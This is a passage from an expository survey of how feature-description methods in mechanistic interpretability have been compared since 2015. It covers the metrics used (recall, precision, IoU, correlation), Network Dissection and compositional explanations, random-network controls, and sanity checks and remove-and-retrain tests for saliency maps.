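# How methods for describing neural network features have been compared, 2015–2026

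## Feature descriptions and what it means to compare them

A feature description is a short text that states what one internal part of a neural network responds to, such as "airplanes" or "days of the week". A network contains thousands or millions of such parts, and training determines what each one does without producing a written explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of networks, write these descriptions, and since about 2015 they have increasingly used software to do it. In 2023 a team at OpenAI used the language model GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL (count from Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*). That is too many descriptions for people to check by reading, so researchers score them and use the scores to compare the methods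 that produced them.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of the harm a wrong description can do. In a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, one neuron is described as "lung opacity", but it responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its films. A clinician who trusted the description would trust the diagnosis for the wrong reason.

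A *unit* is any part of a network that produces a single number, its *activation*, in response to an input. It can be a neuron, a channel of an image network, a direction (a weighted sum of neurons), or a latent of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions. Papers also call a description an explanation, a label or a concept. A *probing dataset* is the collection of inputs on which researchers record a unit's activations to write a description or score one.

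### One neuron with two scores

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a version of the image network VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Unit 150, in the last convolutional layer, became an airplane detector, although none of the training labels is "airplane". Some of the scenes are airfields, hangars and runways, but photographs of those do not always show a plane.

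Bau and colleagues chose the word "airplane" for unit 150 by measuring overlap. The unit produces a 14-by-14 grid of activations for each photograph, which they enlarged to the photograph's size. They counted the unit as active wherever its activation was in the top 1% of its values across all positions and photographs. They used a separate segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to each kind of object, to map where each of 1,825 concepts appeared in every photograph. They then compared the unit's active regions with each concept's regions and named the unit after the concept with the greatest overlap, which was "airplane" at 9.0%.

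Matching an outline pixel by pixel is hard. Even the segmentation model that served as the reference reaches a mean overlap of only 23.4% on objects, so the unit's nine percent does not necessarily mean it failed. Bau and colleagues also tried the easier task of detecting whether a photograph contains an airplane anywhere. They set a threshold on the unit's highest activation in each picture from ImageNet, a different collection. This crude detector reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on pictures with and without airplanes) of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

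So the same unit and the same word can earn 9.0% or 85.6%, and neither figure is a mistake.

### Two lists and four choices

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) describe what all such scores have in common. Each one compares two lists of equal length. The list *a* holds the unit's activation on every input in the probing dataset. The list *c* records whether the described concept is present in each of those inputs, as 1 or 0 or as a value in between, such as the fraction of human raters who see it. A score is a formula that takes *a* and *c* and returns one number. Oikarinen and colleagues fit the evaluations of 19 earlier studies into this scheme, including studies on images and on text, with paid raters and without any human involvement. The scheme also fits newer work such as *NeuronScope* (2026), a method for language models in which a simulator uses the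 description to predict the neuron's activation on unseen text. Those predictions are the list *c*, and the score is their correlation with the real activations.

Behind every score lie four choices, and the two scores for unit 150 differ on all of them.

| Choice | The 9.0% score | The 85.6% score |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | overlap (intersection over union) | balanced accuracy |
| Source of concept labels | segmentation model | ImageNet's own labels, "airliner" and "warplane" |
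| Granularity | pixel | whole image |
| Probing dataset | held-out scene photographs | ImageNet photographs |

The choice of where to get concept labels depends mostly on money and coverage. A dataset with ready-made labels is cheap to use, but its vocabulary is fixed. *Network Dissection* (2017), which introduced the overlap method, acknowledges that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept missing from the labelled dataset. Human raters can judge any text description, but they are expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having three raters label every image for one neuron and one description costs about $600. A model can label everything cheaply, but it adds its own errors. Some researchers instead have a generative model make new inputs from the description, so that the prompt also serves as the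 label. They then usually treat all ordinary inputs as lacking the concept, though some of those surely contain it.

Whether a description counts as correct depends on the granularity of the comparison. Suppose a photograph shows a plane on a runway and the unit is active only over the tarmac. The description "airplane" matches the unit's activity when the image is scored as a whole, but not when it is scored pixel by pixel. The same issue arises in text, where a description can be compared with activity over whole passages or over individual tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes.

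The choice of probing dataset matters partly because describing a unit is usually a search. Yan and colleagues define the description as the candidate concept with the highest similarity to the unit on the probing dataset. With many candidates, one may fit well by luck, so a description should be scored on different inputs from those used to write it. Yan and colleagues also show that, when the metric is plain accuracy and *C* candidates are scored on *n* independently drawn inputs, every candidate's measured score lies within √(ln(2*C*/δ) / (2*n*)) of its true value with probability 1 − δ. For 1,825 candidates, 36,500 images and δ = 0.05, that margin is only 1.2 percentage points. For the overlap metric, however, *n* counts only the inputs on which the unit is active or the concept is present. With 50 such inputs, the margin grows to 33 points, so rare concepts need very large datasets.

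### Four metrics and a "pets" neuron

Three of the common metrics need yes-or-no lists. Researchers typically count a unit as active on some top fraction of inputs, 5% for instance, and a concept as present where its label is at least 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues then define:

- Recall: of the inputs on which the unit is active, the fraction that contain the concept.
- Precision: of the inputs that contain the concept, the fraction on which the unit is active.
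- Intersection over union (IoU): the number of inputs with both an active unit and the concept, divided by the number with at least one of the two.

Pearson correlation can use the raw numbers and needs no cut-off. It is

*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − mean *a*)(*cᵢ* − mean *c*) / √[Σ(*aᵢ* − mean *a*)² · Σ(*cᵢ* − mean *c*)²],

where *i* runs over the inputs. It reaches 1 when the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion, sits near 0 when they have no linear relation, and goes down to −1 when one falls as the other rises.

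Oikarinen and colleagues use six pictures to show how much the metric matters: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron is active only on the pets, so its list *a* is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The table gives scores for four candidate descriptions. The original example doesn't include the correlations, but they can be calculated from the same lists.

| Description | List *c* | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
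|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

The description "animal" is far too broad, but its recall is a perfect 3/3 because the three pictures that activate the neuron, two dogs and a cat, all show animals. Recall doesn't count the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't activate it. Precision does, so "animal" scores only 3/6. But precision can be perfect for a description that is too narrow. "Dog" scores 2/2 even though it leaves out the cat, and "cat" scores 1/1 from a single picture. Of the three metrics in the original example, only IoU gives a perfect score only to "pet", with "dog" scoring 2/3 and "animal" 3/6.

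Correlation also ranks "pet" highest, but it is undefined for "animal" because a list of six 1s has no variation. A probing dataset that contains only animals is therefore poorly suited to testing the description "animal". If the dataset also included a picture of a car, on which the neuron stays inactive, the correlation for "animal" would be 0.35.

This small example matters because many studies have shown human raters only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and asked whether the description fits them. That measures only recall, and a rater who saw the two dogs and the cat could reasonably approve "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 metrics for these two errors, and only five passed.

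Huang and colleagues distinguish precision from recall by reading a description as a claim that the neuron activates on all and only the inputs that match it. Precision tests the "all" and recall tests the "only". For the description "years between 2000 and 2003", precision drops if the neuron stays inactive on "2001", and recall drops if it activates on "pizza".

Both definitions treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the description as a prediction of it. Other work treats the concept as the truth and the neuron as a detector for it, which swaps the names of recall and precision and causes confusion in the literature. Zhou and colleagues, who ran an early human study in 2015, used "precision" for what Oikarinen and colleagues call recall. Yan and colleagues also use the detector convention, although the same three people used the other convention in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.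 IoU and correlation are the same under both conventions. The following sections use recall and precision as defined in the list above.

A good score also does not mean that a unit and a concept match only each other. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of data points and shows that searching for a unit to fit a concept can lead to different pairings than searching for a concept to fit a unit. In VGG-16, for example, Bau and colleagues found more than one airplane unit.

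The two lists also leave out how a unit's activation affects the network's output, covering only what makes the unit activate. Oikarinen and colleagues consider descriptions of that effect equally important, but think they may require different methods.

### Baselines, controls and progress

An IoU of 0.67 means little on its own. Researchers can interpret it using a *baseline*, a rival method scored in the same way, or a *control*, a comparison that removes what the score should detect.

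Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, show why comparing two methods with each other cannot replace comparing each with a control. They studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations and predict, for instance, each word's part of speech. A simple linear probe got 97.2% right and a more flexible one got 97.3%. Hewitt and Liang then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same probes to predict those tags, which a probe can learn only by memorising which word has which tag. The flexible probe still reached 92.8%, while the linear one reached 71.2%. The gap between a probe's accuracy on real and random tags, which they call selectivity, was therefore 4.5 points for the flexible probe and 26.0 for the linear one. Most of the flexible probe's accuracy on the real task could have come from memorisation,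 and comparing the probes on that task alone would not have revealed this.

For descriptions, the obvious control is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that sparse autoencoders often score about as well on such networks as on trained ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for controls of this kind across the field. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found "significant" brain responses. The paper also lists milder controls, such as resetting one block of a network or using a partly trained copy, each of which tests something different. Some papers call their controls baselines. Heap and colleagues write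 of "randomized baselines", and Huang and colleagues use "baselines" for random pairings of neurons with descriptions, but both are controls in the sense above. The distinction between baselines and controls matters because a new method can beat every rival even when all the methods, including the new one, do just as well on a random network.

Rising scores in successive papers are therefore weak evidence of progress. Research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, has had this problem. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and Cremonesi (2019) found that conceptually simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 neural methods whose results they could reproduce. A related paper, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), blames weak baselines, the use of weak new methods as baselines in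 later papers, and results that are hard to compare or reproduce. Comparisons of feature descriptions can have all of these problems. Three tests help to show whether a new method is an improvement.

The first question is whether later methods win on a measure that their authors did not choose. In their study with paid raters, Oikarinen and colleagues used correlation, the metric they recommend, to compare five methods for describing vision neurons. Linear Explanations, a 2024 method by two of the same authors, won with an average of 0.19. They suggest that it won because it was the only one built to fit the whole range of activations, which correlation also measures. The result may well be right, but the method's own authors helped choose the metric. Self-interest is a less likely explanation for the rest of the ranking. CLIP-Dissect, their method from 2023, scored 0.16 and beat two later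 methods that use large language models, one of them from the same laboratory.

Critiques should also lead other groups to change their practice, for example by dropping the faulty metric or reporting the missing control. These changes are better evidence of a critique's effect than citations, since a paper can cite a critique without changing its methods.

Finally, results should repeat. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) distinguish reliability, whether a score comes out the same when measured again, from validity, whether it measures what it should. They examine only reliability because they argue that validity depends on it. Under three of their four metrics, the ten best-scoring latents on one random sample of text overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Reliability alone is not enough, though, since recall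 on the six animal pictures would give "animal" a perfect score every time.

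## 2015–2020: Matching neurons to labelled images

People wrote descriptions of image units before software did. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), which appeared at a conference in 2015, studied two convolutional networks with the same design. In a convolutional network, each unit scans the whole image and produces a grid of activations. One network had learned to name the objects in ImageNet photographs, and the other had learned to name the scene in photographs from a collection called Places.

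For each unit, Zhou and colleagues collected the 60 images that activated it most strongly and cut each one down to the part that affected the activation. They found that part by covering an 11-pixel-wide patch of the image at about 5,000 positions and recording how much the activation changed. Crowd workers then named the common theme of the 60 cut-outs in their own words and marked any that didn't fit. Around 60% of the units in each layer had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, although the training labels named only scenes. Of the layer's 256 units, 115 did not detect objects.

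Zhou and colleagues also matched the names the workers had given by hand to the categories of SUN, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, and measured how well each unit's active regions fitted the outlines. Two years later, some of the same researchers used this check to describe the units. They took each unit's name from the labelled outlines, so no worker had to look at the unit.

### Network Dissection, step by step

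To get enough labelled pixels, *Network Dissection* merged five existing image collections into one, called Broden. Its 1,197 concepts are scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. *Network Dissection* merged synonyms, ignored positional words such as "left" and "top", and dropped 29 labels that were too general, such as "machine" for a car. A pixel can carry several labels, so one on a black cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Coverage is uneven, with an average of 38 images per scene concept and 59,250 per colour.

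The method then treats each unit as if it were trying to outline one of these concepts:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's grid of activations.
2. Find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all grid positions across all images.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its image, filling in the gaps by interpolation, and mark every pixel above that value as active.
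4. For each concept, compute the IoU between the active pixels and the pixels labelled with the concept, adding up the counts over all images before dividing.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.
6. Count the different concepts that have a detector in the layer. Fifteen building units add only one to this count of "unique detectors".

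Here is step 4 for an imaginary unit, the concept "lamp" and three photographs.

| Photograph | Active pixels | Lamp pixels | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 400 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Sunset | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Office | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 700 | 200 | 1,000 |

The IoU is 200/1,000, or 0.20. Averaging the three photographs' separate scores would give 0.13. The method pools the pixels first, so large lamps count for more than small ones.

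This unit's IoU would be five times the cut-off, but 0.04 does look low. If the active region and the concept's region are equally large, an IoU of 0.04 means that the overlap covers only about 8% of each. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critique, objects that the original paper does not justify the value, and that even the best units it shows reach only 0.30. However, two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels have an expected IoU of about 0.0025, one sixteenth of the cut-off. That comparison slightly favours the method, since each label is the best of 1,197 candidates.

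*Network Dissection* defends the cut-off on the grounds that other values change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of networks stable. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to rank networks, but it doesn't show whether "lamp" is the right word for a particular unit.

### Networks as the thing compared

The paper mostly ranked networks, using the same method to describe the units in each. The exception was a rating study that compared the method's descriptions with ones written by crowd workers, which were the only alternative because no other method labelled units automatically in 2017.

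ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects. Networks trained without human labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One trained to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, sharply reduced the number of unique detectors, even though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

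*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version, breaks down the AlexNet units that raters found interpretable. Colour units fell from 36 of 57 in the first layer to 12 of 194 in the fifth, while object units rose from two to 114.

However, the count of unique detectors is biased toward wider layers, which have more chances to match a concept. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, they found many more unique detectors at almost the same accuracy. The ResNet in their comparison had 2,048 units in its last layer. They list this effect of width among the possible biases of their method. When they divided each count by the number of units, VGG ranked first.

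### Rotating the units

Earlier research had suggested that a random weighted sum of units would look just as interpretable as a single unit, in which case labelling individual units would make little sense. *Network Dissection* tested this on the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer by rotating them, which means replacing each unit with a weighted sum of all 256. The weights were random, except that they had to form an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all the information in the layer. Redrawing a map's grid lines at a new angle similarly changes the towns' coordinates without moving the towns. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network's answers stay the same.

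Rotating the layer reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the angle. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets and found fewer unique detectors in both. They also retrained the upper layers on top of a rotated layer and reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without rotation.

This early control was strong because it changed only the choice of units and kept the images, concept list, threshold, metric and information in the layer the same. The rotated units went through the same search, so a lenient threshold combined with a long concept list can't explain most of the detectors. Rotated units still produced about a fifth as many detectors, which suggests that some concepts will match a direction in almost any set. But the control works only on a whole layer, so it can't identify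 which individual labels are doubtful.

### Formulas instead of single words

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept nearly all of the earlier method, including the 0.5% threshold and IoU, but allowed a unit's label to be a logical formula that joins Broden concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For example, one unit in a ResNet-18 scene network got the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

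With 1,105 concepts and three ways of joining them, there are about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts, far too many to try them all. Mu and Andreas instead used beam search, which starts with the ten single concepts that have the highest IoU, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

The mean IoU over the layer's 512 units rose 68%, from 0.059 with single concepts (the Network Dissection result) to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For example, the best single concept for unit 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, which includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excludes football fields, has an IoU of 0.17. The longer formula shows that the unit responds to sports grounds in general, for which Broden has no single label.

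### Is a longer formula a better description?

Raising the length limit can never lower the best IoU, because the search still considers shorter formulas. IoU is also used both to choose the formula and to evaluate it, so a rise in IoU is not good evidence here. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) made this objection in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* and proposed a different metric, detection accuracy. It is the share of images containing the described concept in which the unit's active region overlaps that concept. This is precision, as the previous section defined it, applied to whole images.

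The advantage of three-concept formulas over single concepts depended on the metric. In ResNet-18, the three-concept formula scored higher than the single concept for 99.8% of units by IoU, but for only 43% by detection accuracy. In AlexNet, the figures were 100% and 61%. As Makinwa and colleagues raised the maximum formula length from one concept to ten, average IoU generally rose while average detection accuracy generally fell.

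But detection accuracy has the opposite bias. A description can have perfect precision because it is too narrow, as with the "dog" and "cat" labels for the pets neuron. Adding "OR tennis court" to a formula brings in many new images, and unless the unit is active in most of them, detection accuracy drops even if the longer formula is closer to the truth. When Makinwa and colleagues used detection accuracy to choose among the formulas on the short list, 438 of the 512 units got a single concept. The scores of these descriptions were also less closely related to the network's accuracy than before, and the researchers concluded that the measure was not suited to choosing formulas this way. It worked better as a rule for when to stop adding concepts.

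Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88 meaningful units, 28 had formulas whose words have no obvious connection. For example, a unit that seems to detect vertical rails had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". This formula may fit the unit well, but few readers would guess "rails" from it without seeing the images.

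The most persuasive evidence for the formulas is that Mu and Andreas could use them to predict how the network would fail, a test that doesn't depend on IoU. The unit for water that is not blue contributes strongly to the answer "swimming hole", so they edited a photograph to make the water blue, and the network's answer changed to "grotto". Several other networks made the same mistake. Mu and Andreas chose these cases by hand, so the examples show that some formulas are useful, but not how many.

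Two formulas can also have the same score but make different claims. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. With Broden's overlapping concepts, beam search returned a different formula from this search for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. For the ResNet units whose formula changed, the new search raised mean IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077.

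The changes in wording could matter more. Beam search had described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which implies that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so this was untested. The exact search found a formula with the same IoU that applied the exception only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms.

### What the top 0.5% leaves out

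All these scores use only the highest 0.5% of a unit's activations. Zhou, Bau and colleagues varied this threshold. They found fewer object units with a stricter threshold, and more units with general labels, such as colours, with a looser one. For example, under a looser threshold, a unit that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses were both labelled "brown". They took this as a reason to keep the threshold strict, so that the labels reflect what is specific to each unit.

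Part of the effect is arithmetic, though. A unit that is active on 0.5% of pixels can overlap with any concept on at most 0.5% of pixels. If a colour fills an eighth of all pixels, its IoU with the unit can't exceed 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, the cut-off. The strict activation threshold therefore rules out very common concepts, whatever the unit detects.

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and searched for the best three-concept formula in each. A faster search made this practical by cutting the time per unit from over an hour to less than two minutes. The formulas' average IoU was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for ordinary compositional formulas and 0.05 for single concepts, and a higher IoU is usually taken to mean a better description.

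The scores for the separate ranges weaken that reading. IoU was highest for the weakest activations, at 0.27, and fell steadily to 0.09 for the strongest. The formulas for the weakest range were often like "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recurred across many units. La Rosa and colleagues then ran their method on untrained networks and got formulas of this kind in every range. They concluded that the search returns such default labels when activations are random. Large regions overlap a great deal by chance. Two unrelated regions that each cover 40% of the pixels have an expected IoU of 0.25. IoUs from different ranges therefore can't be compared directly.

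This control also gives some support to the original threshold. In the trained ResNet-18, 93% of the weakest ranges had default labels, but none of the two strongest did. The labels that Network Dissection and its successor take from the strongest activations are therefore not the ones that random activations produce, but they are still incomplete. La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of units respond to unrelated concepts across all five activation ranges, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found using only the strongest activations. One unit's formulas covered windmills, closets and amusement parks. Both percentages depend on the researchers' own reading of the formulas.

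Practice changed little in response. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) had already applied the 0.5% threshold and the 0.04 cut-off to chest X-rays, on the grounds that only the comparison between networks mattered. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) also used both values. La Rosa and colleagues had recommended reporting six measures together because each has a weakness. But the exact search that two of these researchers published in 2025 optimises only IoU, and its main experiments again use the top 0.5%.

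### What a closed list leaves out

A unit can only get a label that is in the dataset. Zhou, Bau and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of something Broden has no label for. They also mention concepts that are finer than its labels, such as the leg of a wooden stool. A unit that responds to such legs would overlap only slightly with "chair" and might not count as a detector. OR-formulas can sometimes approximate a missing concept, as with the sports grounds.

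In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection twice to 123 units of a ResNet-18 scene network, once with ADE20k as the probing dataset and once with Pascal, both of which are parts of Broden. Sixty of the units got very different labels from the two datasets. Some examples follow, with the IoU in brackets.

| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
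|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) |

The labels in the first two pairs have similar meanings or belong to the same scene. Those in the other three do neither, although every score in the table is above 0.04. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the label from one dataset usually scored below the cut-off on the other, which makes it less likely that a unit responds to both concepts, such as pool tables and horses. They suspect that the labels differ because the datasets contain different things. For instance, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They advise choosing a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data.

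A unit's label can depend on which photographs are used. This is a more serious problem for the method than the low cut-off, because it affects the labels themselves. The ranking of networks could still hold if each network loses about the same number of good labels. But the description of a single unit becomes unreliable, since a reader who sees only "horse, 0.171" can't tell that another set of photographs would have produced "pool table".

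One response was to stop using fixed lists and have models write free text, which the section on written descriptions covers. Another was to keep the formulas but replace the human labels. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin let the user name any concepts and have a segmentation model outline them in the images, then run the search as before. This removes the need for hand-labelled pixels, but the method still relies on outlines. *CoSy* (2024), a framework for evaluating descriptions, notes that this requirement limits the compositional method mainly to convolutional units. Someone also still has to think of a concept before the search can find it.

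## 2017–2021: Warnings from heat maps and top examples

A heat map, also called a saliency map or an attribution map, explains a single prediction. It gives each pixel of an image, or each word of a text, a number for how much it mattered to the network's answer, and software usually displays these numbers as colours over the input. Unlike a feature description, a heat map contains no words and covers only one input. But people tend to believe both when they look plausible, and several of the tests later used on descriptions came from research on heat maps.

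The simplest heat map shows the gradient, which is how much the score for a class such as "bird" would change if a pixel changed slightly. Many other methods start from it:

- Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank one to the real one, then multiplies it by the difference between the two.
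- SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of the image.
- Guided Backpropagation traces the gradient back through the network and drops negative values on the way.
- GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map. Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from Guided Backpropagation.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

A heat map that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is absent. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two ways.

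In the first test, they replaced the weights of the image network Inception v3 with random numbers, starting at the output and working down through all 17 blocks. After each step, they recomputed the map and compared it with the original using several measures, including rank correlation, which is high when two maps rank the pixels similarly by importance.

The gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. For Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, the result depended on the measure. Their rank correlation with the original maps dropped to about zero almost at once when the measure included whether a pixel counted for or against the class, but stayed higher when it ignored this sign. The outline of the bird in the photograph also remained visible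 after many blocks were random. Both methods multiply by the image, so some of the picture remains in the map whatever the network computes. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers, which left the shapes recognisable.

The second test kept the training method but shuffled the labels. The network could only memorise the labels of its training images, and it did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten zero as evidence for the answer. Adebayo and colleagues compare shuffling the labels to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. An explanation that stays the same afterwards can't have depended on the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

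They also ran an edge detector, an image filter that uses no network, and its output looked much like some of the heat maps. A person who sees the outline of a bird in a heat map may well conclude that the network looked at the bird. Later researchers adapted these ideas to descriptions by scoring descriptions of random networks and by testing whether a metric's score changes when a description is made worse.

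### Noise can pass the test

Some of the failures may have come from the way Adebayo and colleagues ran the test. For example, Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the attribution scores. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on how one randomises the weights.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made a more basic objection. One of the measures in the original study was structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two maps *A* and *B* patch by patch:

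SSIM = [(2*μ*ₐ*μ*ᵦ + *C*₁) / (*μ*ₐ² + *μ*ᵦ² + *C*₁)] · [(2*σ*ₐᵦ + *C*₂) / (*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵦ² + *C*₂)]

Here *μ*ₐ and *μ*ᵦ are the patches' means, *σ*ₐ² and *σ*ᵦ² their variances, *σ*ₐᵦ their covariance, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so the second factor is too, and the maps count as very different. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks look somewhat like noise, which may partly explain their success.

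Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should partly survive randomisation. When only the upper layers are random, the lower layers work as before. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so the lake should stay unimportant in the map. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Their formula implies that if the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, random weights let the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one at most about 3% of the time. In a ResNet, shortcuts also carry signals past each layer, so randomising one layer may barely change the network's output.

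To see whether this mattered in practice, Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 regions that each map rated highest and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided Backpropagation did much better than the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, although it had done worse than them under randomisation. This doesn't prove that Guided Backpropagation is right, since blurring produces unnatural images, as they acknowledge. Their argument about lower layers also can't explain why its maps changed so little when no trained layer was left. But their argument about noise holds whichever method is best. They conclude that randomisation should be a pass-or-fail test of whether a map depends on the weights at all, and that it can't rank the methods that pass.

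Researchers adopted the test quickly. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) appeared within a year, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the test. The 2025 paper found that its maps changed a great deal under randomisation and took this as a sign that they show what the model really sees. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because a map of random dots would also change a great deal.

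### Removing pixels and retraining

Another way to check a heat map is to delete the pixels it marks as important and see whether the network does worse. But a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the network may do worse because of the holes rather than the missing information.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by training new networks on the damaged images. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

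1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the pixels with the highest values, for instance the top 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average over five training runs.

Accuracy should fall further when the map is better. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of making maps with two controls that don't depend on the network, choosing pixels at random and with an edge detector. These are some of their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

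| How the pixels were chosen | Accuracy with 90% removed |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.4% |

With intact images, accuracy was 76.7%. The three basic methods did worse than picking pixels at random. The last two methods in the table make 15 maps from noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Plain SmoothGrad, which only averages the maps, also did no better than random choice.

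Without retraining, removing 90% of the pixels at random cut accuracy to 0.5%, so almost any map would have seemed to identify important pixels. Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which only four of 16 features carried information, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until the 12 useless features were gone.

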